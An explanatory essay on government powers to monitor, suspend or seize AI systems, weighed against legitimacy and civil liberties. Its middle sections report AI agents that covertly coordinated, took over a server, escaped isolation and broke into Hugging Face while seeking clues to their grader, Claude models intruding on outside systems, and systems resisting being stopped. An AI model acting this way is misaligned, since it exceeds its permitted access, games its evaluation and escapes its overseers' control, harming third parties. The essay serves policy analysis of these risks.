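# Government Monitoring and Seizure of AI Systems to Prevent Catastrophe, and the Cost to Legitimacy and Civil Liberties

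## The powers in question, and what legitimacy and civil liberties mean

Governments that fear a catastrophe from artificial intelligence can require reports from the companies that build it, monitor the chips that AI systems run on, demand access to a system, order it taken offline or take it over. The United States used one of these powers in June 2026, when it ordered the AI company Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as Perez (2026) recounts in *The Law of Stop*. Defenders of such powers argue that some dangers from AI would arrive too fast, and do damage too lasting, for ordinary law to handle. Critics answer that coercion gives a government temporary control but undermines its legitimacy, erodes its citizens' liberties and loses it the cooperation of the people who know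 most about the systems.

### Models, weights and compute

A general-purpose AI model is a program that can carry out many kinds of task, from drafting letters to writing software. Developers build one by running huge amounts of data through layers of connected nodes and adjusting the strength of the connections when the output is wrong. These strengths are numbers called weights. Once training ends, the weights are for most practical purposes the model, so anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run it. Companies need a great deal of compute, meaning chips and processing time, both to train a model and to serve it to customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

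A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time. The models that meet that definition change every few months, which makes it hard to use in legislation, so California's 2025 law on frontier AI uses a fixed amount of compute instead. AGORA's archive copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of adjustment. Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The legislators acknowledged that models behind the frontier might come to pose catastrophic risks too, and they told a state agency to review the definition every year.

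The same law sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. People who argue about emergency powers usually mean something far larger, such as mass death or a lasting loss of human control. Loss of control has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, by Perez's account, OpenAI agents under test got onto the open internet and broke into the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company, which detected and stopped them. California's definition excludes risks from the lawful activity of the federal government, so it may not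 cover a model that becomes dangerous while the government is using it.

### Seven powers, in order of intrusion

| Power | What the state obtains | What the company keeps | Can the state undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Documents that the company writes | Everything else, including the choice of words | It can end the duty, but it keeps the knowledge |
| Monitoring | A continuing flow of data on chips, training runs, companies or users | Control of the model | It can stop watching; the stored data remain |
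| Inspection | A direct look at records, premises or a model under test | Control and custody of the model | Inspectors leave with what they have learned |
| Forced access | Testing or use of the model over the company's objection | Its own copy and its other customers | It can give up access, but not reverse past uses |
| Suspension order | A stop, and nothing else | Weights, chips and staff | Largely, if the stop is short; some customers will not return |
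| Seizure | Custody or control of weights, chips or the company | Its staff's knowledge, and any copy the state misses | It can return chips; nobody can prove that it kept no copy of the weights |
| Nationalization | Ownership, and the right to direct future work | For the former owners, compensation where the law grants it | Only by selling the company back, perhaps without its staff |

California's law is a good example of reporting, in which companies themselves supply the information. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks they see in their internal use of frontier models, by default every three months. All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. They may redact what they publish to protect trade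 secrets or security, provided they describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years. The public sees less than the state does, because incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests.

Reporting starts to become monitoring when it is continuous. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, in force from 2023 until January 2025, required developers of powerful models to send the government information "on an ongoing basis" about their training runs, their custody of model weights and their safety tests. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a legal memorandum, traced this requirement to section 705 of the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president collect information for national defense. Officials had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of an industry. President George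 H. W. Bush objected even to those in 1992, saying that gathering such data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately into the lives" of people who own and work in American businesses.

Inspection and forced access can involve the same testers running the same tests, but they differ in whether the company could have refused and in what officials may do with their access. Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements with a federal testing institute in August 2024, and by May 2026 Microsoft, Google and xAI had similar arrangements. Under forced access, the government doesn't need the company's agreement, and it can go beyond testing a model to using it for the state's own purposes.

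A suspension order intrudes on a business far more than an inspection does, but it is easier to reverse. The state gains no secrets and no copy of the model, and it can lift the order the next morning, whereas an inspector cannot unlearn a trade secret. A government that starts with the milder powers is therefore not starting with the most reversible ones. In practice, the weak point of a suspension is the restart. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of them set out completely how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

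The state may be able to control AI development without taking custody of systems through seizure or ownership through nationalization. The Defense Production Act also purports to let the president control the distribution of materials and services. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) pointed out that a government could use this power to corner the supply of compute and end private frontier training without owning any AI company. That would be an extreme form of soft nationalization, in which the state directs a private company without owning it. It is doubtful that the Act allows this much. LawAI found that no administration had used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War.

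### What a government gets when it seizes a model

Seizing an AI model's weights differs from seizing a steel mill or a weapons store because weights are a file that can be copied. When officials take a mill, the owner loses what the state gains, and a court can later return it. Once the army has emptied a weapons store, the people who had the weapons no longer have them. With weights, the state can take a copy while the company keeps running its own, or it can take the company's copy and miss one that a thief made earlier.

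Once a developer has published a model's weights, there is hardly anything left to seize. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on governing such open-weight models, says they "come with no undo button", and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting risks as spreading irreversibly and across borders. Seizure and suspension work, if at all, only on models whose weights the company has not released. This gives governments a reason to act early, when they have the least evidence.

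A government order cannot confiscate the staff's knowledge of how to train, secure and correct a frontier model. The staff can resign and, given money and chips, build another model elsewhere. Chips are the ingredient most like the mill, because they are physical objects that somebody has to make and house. The oversight regime that LawAI's memorandum describes begins with tracking and licensing them.

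Hastings-Woodhouse observes that the state was involved in nuclear weapons and space exploration in a way it has not been in AI, which private companies developed with little government oversight. Officials who want control of a frontier model therefore have to take it from a company with customers. ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in early December 2026, over 100 million of them paying, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese news brief relaying Bloomberg. Closing a mill hurts its customers gradually, as their stocks run down, but withdrawing a model affects all of its users at once, many of them in countries that had no part in the decision. Perez also warns that halting AI agents, systems that act in the world with little supervision, at one point can leave their activity running at another.

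### Legitimacy as belief and as right

The descriptive sense of "legitimacy" comes largely from the German sociologist Max Weber. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*, Weber (1922) distinguished power, the ability to get one's way against resistance, from authority, which requires some willingness to obey. Habit and self-interest supply part of that willingness, but Weber thought them too unreliable to sustain a system of rule by themselves, so rulers also cultivate a belief in their right to command. That belief can rest on tradition, devotion to an exceptional leader, or legality. An official who orders an AI model offline relies on legality, so people owe the official obedience only within the limits of the office.

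Legitimacy in the normative sense is the right to rule, regardless of what people believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) surveys rival accounts of where that right comes from. It also reports John Rawls's view that legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so an institution can be legitimate and still act unjustly. If Rawls is right, a false alarm (an intervention against a system that would never have caused the feared harm) is not illegitimate merely because it was mistaken.

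In *The Legitimation of Power*, the British political theorist David Beetham (1991) proposed judging legitimacy by public evidence. He called Weber's influence on the subject an almost unqualified disaster, because treating legitimacy as only belief implies that a government can gain it through good publicity and that the communist regimes of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 for lack of public relations. Beetham asks instead whether power is lawful, whether beliefs shared by rulers and ruled justify the rules behind it, and whether the ruled have shown consent, for example by voting or signing a contract. Breaking the rules is illegitimacy, rules without support in shared beliefs produce a legitimacy deficit, and the withdrawal of consent is delegitimation. All three are matters of degree.

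Beetham's scheme suits AI well because a shutdown can pass one of its tests and fail another, and because it can be applied to an order only days old without polling the public. It also helps in judging "voluntary" arrangements. For Beetham, an agreement counts as consent even if the signer acts out of self-interest, but not if the signer is under manifest duress. OpenAI delayed a model in June 2026 at the government's request, but Perez writes that it did so under protest, so its compliance is weak evidence of consent.

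Philosophers tend to base the right to rule on consent, procedure or results. John Locke based it on consent, but David Hume objected that nearly all actual states began in violence. Pure proceduralists hold that a fair democratic process makes its decisions legitimate, whatever they are. David Estlund replies that tossing a coin is fair too. Joseph Raz looked to results, holding that an authority is legitimate if people are likely to act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by judging for themselves. On his account, an agency with real expertise in AI could have a claim to obedience that a minister acting on a hunch would lack.

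The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, distinguished input legitimacy, government by the people, from output legitimacy, government for the people. The case for emergency powers over AI relies heavily on output legitimacy, since it holds that the state must be able to prevent disaster. But Scharpf's output legitimacy also includes limits on what a majority may do to individuals and minorities, with independent courts to enforce those limits.

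Scharpf also worried about decisions that affect people outside the electorate. The German central bank's interest rates could put people out of work in France, where no voter had chosen them. An American order that withdraws an AI model worldwide has the same defect, because it affects people who cannot vote in American elections. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) raises this problem with national AI projects, through which one country could end up making decisions for all of humanity.

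The encyclopedia entry leaves open whether a decision can be legitimate without democratic backing when the threat to citizens' lives is enormous, the evidence for what to do is robust, and the democratic process is failing. Its examples are climate change and pandemics. For AI, the condition about evidence is the hardest to meet. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which early action may be useless or harmful and waiting for proof may leave a society exposed.

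### Liberties and their holders

Civil liberties limit what even a legitimate government may do to people. Under John Stuart Mill's harm principle, the classic statement of such limits, the state may restrict someone's conduct only if it harms others. This principle is hard to apply to frontier AI because a developer may have harmed nobody, and the feared harm may come from a stranger's misuse or from the model itself.

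Developers have property rights in their weights, chips and trade secrets. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use. It also forbids taking property without due process, which ordinarily means notice and a chance to contest the decision. Developers also claim freedom of speech in what they publish and what they let a model generate, though lawyers dispute how far weights or a model's output count as speech.

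Privacy is the most serious concern for users. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, and monitoring that included those conversations would expose them to officials. Users also have an interest in access to information, and foreign users have an interest in equal treatment. LawAI explains that American export rules can treat showing a controlled item to a foreign national inside the country as an export. As a result, an engineer on a work visa can lose access to a tool that colleagues can still use.

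Researchers and critics depend on freedom of speech and association to publish flaws, talk to journalists and organize. In July 2026, for example, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories publicly called for an international capacity to control the pace of automated AI development. Researchers and critics also need information, and confidentiality rules like California's keep some of it from them. Occasionally there is good reason for this, because a published method of defeating a safeguard also helps attackers.

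The powers affect these groups unevenly. A suspension order cuts off users' access to the AI system without exposing their conversations, whereas monitoring users exposes what they write but lets them keep using the system.

### An invented case

Suppose a country has a forty-year-old statute, written for telephone exchanges, that lets a minister suspend any communications service for ninety days without giving reasons. The minister uses it against a chatbot with thirty million users, and the courts confirm that the statute covers chatbots. It later emerges that the minister had no evidence of danger, and that a week before the order the company had refused to block questions about the minister's finances. The order was lawful, but hardly anyone in the country, including the minister's own voters, thinks such a power should exist to protect ministers from embarrassment. Beetham would call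 this a legitimacy deficit, because he reserves "illegitimacy" for broken rules, but in the normative sense the order is illegitimate.

Suppose the minister now has good evidence that the chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent to anyone who words the question cleverly. Parliament debates in public and passes a new order by a large majority, and four in five citizens approve. The order bars only residents born abroad from using the chatbot. Weber would have recorded a widespread belief in the order's legitimacy. But it takes a service from several million people because of where they were born, while native-born residents who want to make a nerve agent can still ask how. A foreign-born nurse who relied on the chatbot to translate for patients has a complaint about unequal treatment that public approval does not resolve.

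## The argument that catastrophic AI risk requires emergency powers

In the invented case, parliament had time to debate the chatbot before it acted. Defenders of emergency powers worry about cases in which it would not. Different writers defend different parts of their argument, but put together it runs like this:

1. Some harms from AI are irreversible.
2. A society cannot rely on developers to stop a dangerous system in time.
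3. Ordinary lawmaking is too slow to make up for that.
4. The state could act effectively if it had the power.
5. Going without the power carries a larger expected loss than having it, even counting misuse and everyday costs.

The conclusion that the state should have the power depends on all five premises. Someone can agree that AI may one day kill millions of people and still think that officials would not know when to act, or that they would do more damage with the power than AI would do if they lacked it.

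### Harms that nobody can undo

The best-known argument for extraordinary powers over technology is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (*Global Policy*, 2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been gray, meaning mixed in their effects. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes mostly to luck, and it cannot put a ball back.

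Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states have little capacity to stop people before they act, the world has little capacity to govern itself, and human motives vary so widely that at least a few people would choose destruction even at a cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today) or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade. California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries is about 24 million times lower than that death toll. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

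Black balls come in several types. The right-hand column of this table applies them to AI.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Bostrom's illustration | A possible AI counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, "surprising strangelets" | A technology carries a hidden risk | A first nuclear test that ignites the atmosphere | A model escapes its developer's control during training |
| 1, "easy nukes" | Small groups gain the means of mass destruction | A nuclear explosion that needs only glass, metal and an electric current | Published weights give anyone expert help with a pathogen |
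| 2a, "safe first strike" | Powerful actors gain by striking first | A nuclear power that can disarm its rival in one blow | States rush military AI into service before a rival does |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Many actors each do slight damage | A climate far more sensitive to emissions | Thousands of firms each hand a little more control to AI systems |

An emergency power to shut down or seize an AI model suits few of these cases. It works against "easy nukes" only until the weights spread, after which the state has to watch everyone who might misuse them. Bostrom even imagined a wearable surveillance device for the whole population. The type 2 cases require agreement between countries or among many firms, and a government that shut down only its own country's models might hand the lead to a rival. A shutdown power seems best suited to the hidden risk, but only if the danger shows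 some sign before it causes harm. Anyone who accepts the vulnerable world hypothesis should therefore want powers much broader and more permanent than a suspension order.

Critics attacked that breadth. In Vox in 2018, Kelsey Piper thought Bostrom too optimistic about universal surveillance, because it would not address selective law enforcement or laws that criminalize legitimate conduct. Piper also cited the economist Robin Hanson's concern that stronger global governance could create a single point of failure and reduce competition between political systems. Hanson's concern is harder to answer, because a bad government with perfect surveillance and no rivals might do damage as permanent as a black ball would.

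The case for emergency powers over AI can rest on the claim that some AI harms would be very large, permanent and not too improbable, without relying on Bostrom's hypothesis. Permanence is the easiest part to support, since deaths cannot be reversed and published model weights cannot be recalled. The evidence for scale is weak. Perez, who coded incidents in a public database of AI harms, found only two among 1,213 in which a system resisted an attempt to stop or correct it: a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer, and a chatbot kept returning to one political topic. Neither was serious enough to justify an emergency statute. However, the database snapshot dates from May 2026, two months before the most serious loss of control on record.

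### Whether developers stop in time

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It ran them as agents in isolated environments, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Many of the agents had mistakenly received impossible tasks. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The agents seem to have been looking mainly for clues to how an automated scorer would grade their work.

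OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 gives the dates. On June 27, during an earlier run of the same tests, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the alert to agents using an internal server as an improvised message board, and advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On July 5, after the server crashed, OpenAI took it offline and found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. Testing resumed on July 7. The next day agents were on the public internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into Hugging Face's production systems.

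Hugging Face's own security team and AI agents stopped the intrusion without any government involvement and without knowing where it came from. They had some luck, because by the morning of July 12 many of the attacking agents' runs had ended, including those of all the central coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its data were affected. It connected the attack to its own agents only on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, and only because a separate alert had led its investigators to stolen Hugging Face credentials.

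Ajeya Cotra, one of the independent investigators, wrote in a personal post on Planned Obsolescence that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. On June 27, the developer had the evidence and the ability to stop the run but let it continue. That matters more to the argument about emergency powers than the attack itself.

Anthropic, like OpenAI, has detected problems late. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A blog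 post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), also mentions an eleven-month gap in a misuse filter that the company had not noticed earlier.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's own account of whether its models could cause a catastrophe, argued that severe, pervasive misalignment, meaning harmful aims that the company had failed to detect, was very unlikely in its models. It listed among its limitations that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. On October 20, METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, published a review of the report's case on misalignment. The reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report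 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, there is less reason to expect it to stay low as models become more capable.

Outsiders also see only what the company allows. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it made no redactions. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again found catastrophic risk low, but judged it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, on the ground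 that it could help other developers go faster. That may be a good reason, but it means that neither the public nor a legislature can check the conclusion.

Even before these incidents, some people doubted that companies would restrain themselves. In *Taking control*, a paper first written for Britain's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Miotti (2025) objected that voluntary safety policies presume a model safe until someone shows otherwise. He also pointed out that the policies of the time let a company set aside its own limits if it believed a less careful competitor was about to overtake it. Such a company might stop too late even if everyone in it was honest and alarmed.

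The record of who stops harmful AI is evidence against this argument, because private institutions have stopped slightly more harmful systems than the state has. Perez found that some mechanism interrupted the system in 241 of 1,213 incidents. Private decisions, such as a developer withdrawing a product, accounted for 76 of those stops, and cut-offs by platforms or cloud providers for another 34. Agencies and executives ordered 58, and courts ordered 41. The remaining 32 were technical cut-offs inside the system. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's main failure in July was that it did not know what its agents were doing. Once it knew, it blocked the evaluation within a day. An official with unlimited power to shut down AI systems on July 11 would not have known whose systems to shut down.

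That objection holds against a power only to shut systems down, but it gives little reason to trust developers again. To prevent a repeat, a government would first need reports and inspectors, and then someone able to overrule a duty team like the one on June 27.

The other 972 incidents in Perez's data, about 80 percent, involved no stop at all. This figure overstates how rarely systems are stopped, because the database collects things that went wrong, and a system that someone quietly switched off in time may never appear in it. A withdrawal after the harm is complete also doesn't count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot at a shopping mall ran into a small child and resumed its patrol. Some days later the mall decided to dock its robots, which was too late to count.

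### The speed of ordinary law

On Friday, July 10, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and by Saturday afternoon agents were running code on Hugging Face's servers. No legislature could have passed a law in that time. American lawmakers have also made little progress over a longer period. According to Perez, Congress had enacted no federal rules on stopping AI systems by October 2026, although a member had introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July. The president's June 2026 executive order on frontier AI expressly declines to authorize mandatory licensing or advance approval.

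Perez's data seem at first to strongly support this premise. Perez examined 972 incidents that were not stopped and asked what could have stopped each one. In 340, someone could have acted but did not. In the other 632, a way to stop the incident could have existed but did not; 506 of these lacked legal or institutional authority, and 126 would have required new technology. Perez's typical example is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Researchers and defendants challenged its accuracy and racial skew for years, but no institution existed to suspend it.

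But defenders of emergency powers do not have cases like COMPAS in mind. Authority was the missing piece in only 20 percent of cases where the harm was physical, and in only 14 percent of cases involving agentic systems. The high overall figure comes from informational, economic and social harms, partly because Perez's coding rules counted harm from deepfakes and similar content as a legal gap by default. The agentic figure rests on 35 incidents. Most of those in which technology was the missing piece involved vehicles and robots, and only six involved software agents. The data therefore show that the law is slow to deal with fabricated videos and biased scoring, but they provide almost no evidence about how quickly it would work in a Hugging Face-style emergency.

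The bigger problem for the premise is that even a slow legislature can authorize an agency in advance to act quickly. In March 2019, within days of the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX, the Federal Aviation Administration used statutes Congress had passed long before to ground every aircraft of the type in the United States. The order took effect immediately, on preliminary evidence and before anyone had established the cause. China had grounded the same aircraft two days earlier, but the law was not what delayed the FAA. The slowness of legislation is a good reason not to wait for Congress in the middle of a crisis, but not a reason to keep Congress from deciding in advance who may stop an AI system, on what evidence and for how long.

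The case for emergency powers is also weaker when a disaster happens very quickly. Perez thinks courts and agencies are least equipped to deal with catastrophic harm that unfolds faster than they can act. An agency with weekend staff might have caught the July attack, which lasted three days. If a disaster took twenty minutes, only automatic safeguards at the developer or its cloud provider could stop it, and officials could use emergency powers only to clean up afterward.

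### What a government could still do

*The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest recent treatment of whether governments could act effectively. It starts from a regime that could restrain AI, in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and verify one another's compliance. Such a regime looks possible today because a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips and relatively few data centers hold most of them. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, which are hard to hide, while running the finished model takes only a few.

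Barnett then lists fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option. They fall into four groups: the state loses track of the hardware, the limit on compute stops working, dangerous models already exist, or politics turns against restraint. Barnett rates four as reversible, six as difficult to reverse and five as almost impossible to reverse. Three of the reversible ones are political, such as lobbying by AI companies or a country's refusal to admit inspectors. Everything in the group about dangerous models is rated almost impossible to reverse, from training one to releasing one that can run without human help.

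Progress in training methods is also on the almost irreversible list. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. California's threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 training operations. Two years after a model was trained with that much compute, an equally capable one would need about 10^25 operations at the slow rate and fewer than 3 × 10^22 at the fast one, so California's definition would cover neither. A limit on compute therefore has to keep falling, and the lower it goes, the more laboratories, universities and eventually private computers the state has to watch.

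On this account, the premise is true for now but could become false. Nobody knows when that might happen, because researchers cannot measure how many untracked chips are too many or tell what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Barnett concludes that governments should act early instead of waiting for a clear signal, starting with modest steps such as tracking chips and requiring companies to report on dangerous capabilities.

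If the government acts late, someone may already have copied the weights. The weights of the leading open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Ordinary training also scatters copies across many machines and saves intermediate versions, called checkpoints. Barnett describes verifiably deleting weights as an unsolved problem. After the July attack, OpenAI staff reported by July 23 that they had shut down all work with the family of models responsible and locked down its weights, but on July 29 they shut down another checkpoint they had missed. OpenAI was searching its own systems and had every reason to succeed, so officials raiding an unwilling company would probably do worse. Barnett thinks that if a dangerous model learned to copy itself from server to server, even extreme measures such as shutting down the internet might fail.

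Barnett answers this by applying restraint before anyone trains the dangerous model. That is coherent, but it changes what defenders are asking for. A state that acts before the model exists has to rely on forecasts and keep its controls in place for as long as the danger lasts. Barnett's regime would put standing controls on hardware, and might include tracking AI researchers and regularly interviewing them about their work. The more seriously one takes the problem of copied weights, the less the remedy looks like an emergency power. Barnett also thinks restraint would have to be global.

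The argument also assumes that officials would be able to act effectively. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a hypothetical company whose AI has made its research ten times faster and is slipping out of control. Some employees are alarmed but do not know whom in the government to tell. The paper recommends a hotline, inspectors inside the companies, a dedicated response unit and regular drills, and notes that AI risks were absent from the government's National Preparedness Report. Miotti had already proposed drills to time how long regulators took to halt a training run or withdraw a model. These proposals are sensible, but a government would need to carry them out before anyone could call its action effective, so they offer little support for the assumption.

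A shutdown power could be worth having even if it worked only some of the time. It works best on models that run on a known company's servers, as the most capable commercial ones do today, and worst on stolen or self-copying models. How much weight each case deserves depends on how likely it is.

### Weighing catastrophe against abuse

Defenders need the expected benefit of the power to exceed its expected cost. In symbols, the power is worth having if

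p · e · L > q · A + c

Here p is the chance of catastrophe over some period if the state lacks the power, e is the share of that chance that the power would remove, and L is the loss if the catastrophe happens. On the right, q is the chance that having the power leads to serious abuse, and A is the loss from that abuse. The last term, c, covers harms and expenses that arise even without abuse, such as false alarms, interrupted services and inspectors' salaries.

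Suppose that p is 1 percent, e is 0.3 and q is 0.5 percent. These numbers are purely illustrative. The benefit is then 0.01 × 0.3 × L, or 0.3 percent of L. The cost depends on how bad abuse would be compared with the catastrophe:

| Loss from abuse (A) | Expected benefit | Expected cost of abuse | Left over to cover ordinary costs (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hundredth of L | 0.3% of L | 0.005% of L | 0.295% of L |
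| One tenth of L | 0.3% of L | 0.05% of L | 0.25% of L |
| Six tenths of L | 0.3% of L | 0.3% of L | Nothing |
| Equal to L | 0.3% of L | 0.5% of L | A shortfall of 0.2% of L |

In the second row, where the catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, a little less than a year of world output, the power's benefit would outweigh ordinary costs of up to $250 billion. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months, and Perez cites an estimate that the Gulf Coast lost roughly 60,000 jobs. At $100,000 a job, that would be $6 billion. The power could cause forty mistaken halts of that size before ordinary costs alone outweighed its benefit. Defenders find the argument so compelling because almost any power passes the test if abuse is an ordinary political evil and the catastrophe is enormous.

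The bottom row is different. If abuse could be as bad and as permanent as the catastrophe, A equals L, and dividing both sides by L leaves

p · e > q + c/L

When L is very large, the last term is close to zero and the condition becomes p · e > q, which does not depend on the size of the catastrophe. Pointing out that billions of lives are at stake no longer helps the defender, because they are at stake on both sides of the comparison. For a given chance of catastrophe, the answer depends on how well the power works and how likely it is to be abused. If p is 1 percent and q is 0.5 percent, the power would have to prevent more than half of the risk. With the same p and e at 0.3, the chance of abuse would have to stay below 0.3 percent.

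Weber's observation that authority depends on some willingness to obey suggests how abuse of a power over AI could be that bad. Past tyrannies needed soldiers, clerks and informers, who sometimes stopped cooperating. A government that had taken control of the most capable AI systems might need far fewer of them. Defenders can reply that A must be smaller than L, because people survive a tyranny and may one day overthrow it, whereas nobody recovers from extinction. That is reasonable for extinction, but the devastation of civilization, as Bostrom defines it, could leave up to 85 percent of humanity alive to rebuild, and a tyranny without end might well be worse than that. On the illustrative numbers, A must also be more than slightly smaller than L, since the power fails the test once abuse is more than six tenths as bad as the catastrophe.

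The formula's reliability depends on its inputs, and p is close to a guess. The METR reviewers had access to Anthropic's internal report and still could not say confidently that its methods would detect a higher risk. The historical record of emergency powers provides some evidence about q, though none of it involves AI. Even the sign of e is uncertain, because developers who fear seizure may hide evidence that officials need, in which case the power would increase the danger. Both e and q should also count only what the new power adds. If a government already has export controls and emergency statutes, another power adds less benefit and less harm than the raw numbers suggest.

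Each emergency power should be tested separately. Suppose a suspension order would remove only a fifth of a 1 percent risk, and governments would abuse it 2 percent of the time, four times as often as in the example above, perhaps to silence an inconvenient chatbot. Because the state gets no copy of the model and the order can expire, suppose the loss from abuse is a twentieth of L. The benefit is 0.2 percent of L and the expected loss from abuse is 0.1 percent, so the power passes if ordinary costs are small. Seizure might remove more of the risk, say the original 30 percent, and governments might abuse it only 0.5 percent of the time. But seizure gives the state the model itself. If that makes the worst abuse as bad as the catastrophe, seizure fails, because the expected loss of 0.5 percent of L exceeds the benefit of 0.3 percent.

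## Whether a lasting risk can count as an emergency

When a government shuts down an AI system with fewer checks than ordinary law requires, it usually justifies this by calling the situation an emergency. This implies that the danger is close, that there is no time for the usual procedures, and that those procedures will resume once the danger has passed. AI risk may not fit this description. Most theories of emergency power were developed with invasions, riots and bombings in mind, and three cases show how far they can be applied to other dangers.

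In the first case, AI agents have escaped their developer's control and are breaking into other companies' computers. OpenAI's agents did this in July 2026, but in this case nobody has managed to stop them. In the second, someone has found a way around the safeguards of a model that a company runs on its own servers and offers to the public. In the third, a company has begun a training run that may produce a dangerous model in a year.

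| Case | Is the danger imminent? | Does delay foreclose action? | Will normal conditions return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway agents | Yes, the harm has started | Yes, if the agents can copy themselves elsewhere | Probably, once someone has found and stopped every copy |
| Bypassed model | Only if someone is using the bypass to prepare serious harm | Partly: the company can fix the model later, but it cannot take back what the model has already explained | Yes, until someone finds the next bypass |
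| Training run | No | Not for months, but perhaps very suddenly once the model exists and someone can steal it | Not on any date that anyone can name |

The runaway agents are an emergency on almost any definition. The training run is harder to classify, because it is not urgent now but may be impossible to control by the time it is. If the company in the bypass case had published its model's weights, the chance to withdraw the model would already be gone, so delay would not rule out any further options.

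### Fixed terms and unlimited discretion

*The Emergency Constitution* (Ackerman, 2004) describes how the Roman Republic limited emergency rule. In a crisis, the Senate could propose that the two consuls, Rome's ordinary chief executives, appoint a dictator. A consul could not choose himself, so neither had much to gain from exaggerating the danger. The dictator had vast military and police powers, but he depended on the Senate for money and could not start an offensive war. He had to leave office after six months, and his term could not be renewed. About ninety men held the office over three centuries, and none stayed past the limit.

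This arrangement assumed that an emergency was a task, such as repelling an army, that one person could finish in six months. It broke down once Rome dropped the fixed term. In *Dictatorship*, the German jurist Carl Schmitt (1926) recounts that Rome had no dictators between 202 and 82 BC. The title then went to Sulla for an indefinite period and later to Caesar, at first for a year and eventually for life.

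Six months would probably be enough to deal with the runaway agents or the bypassed model. But a dictator appointed for six months at the start of the training run would have to leave halfway through it. Ackerman, a constitutional lawyer, thinks such hard deadlines are a mistake. Poland's constitution allows an emergency of 90 days and one extension of 60, after which it ends regardless of what is happening in the country. In Ackerman's view, a gap like that between law and reality encourages officials to break the law.

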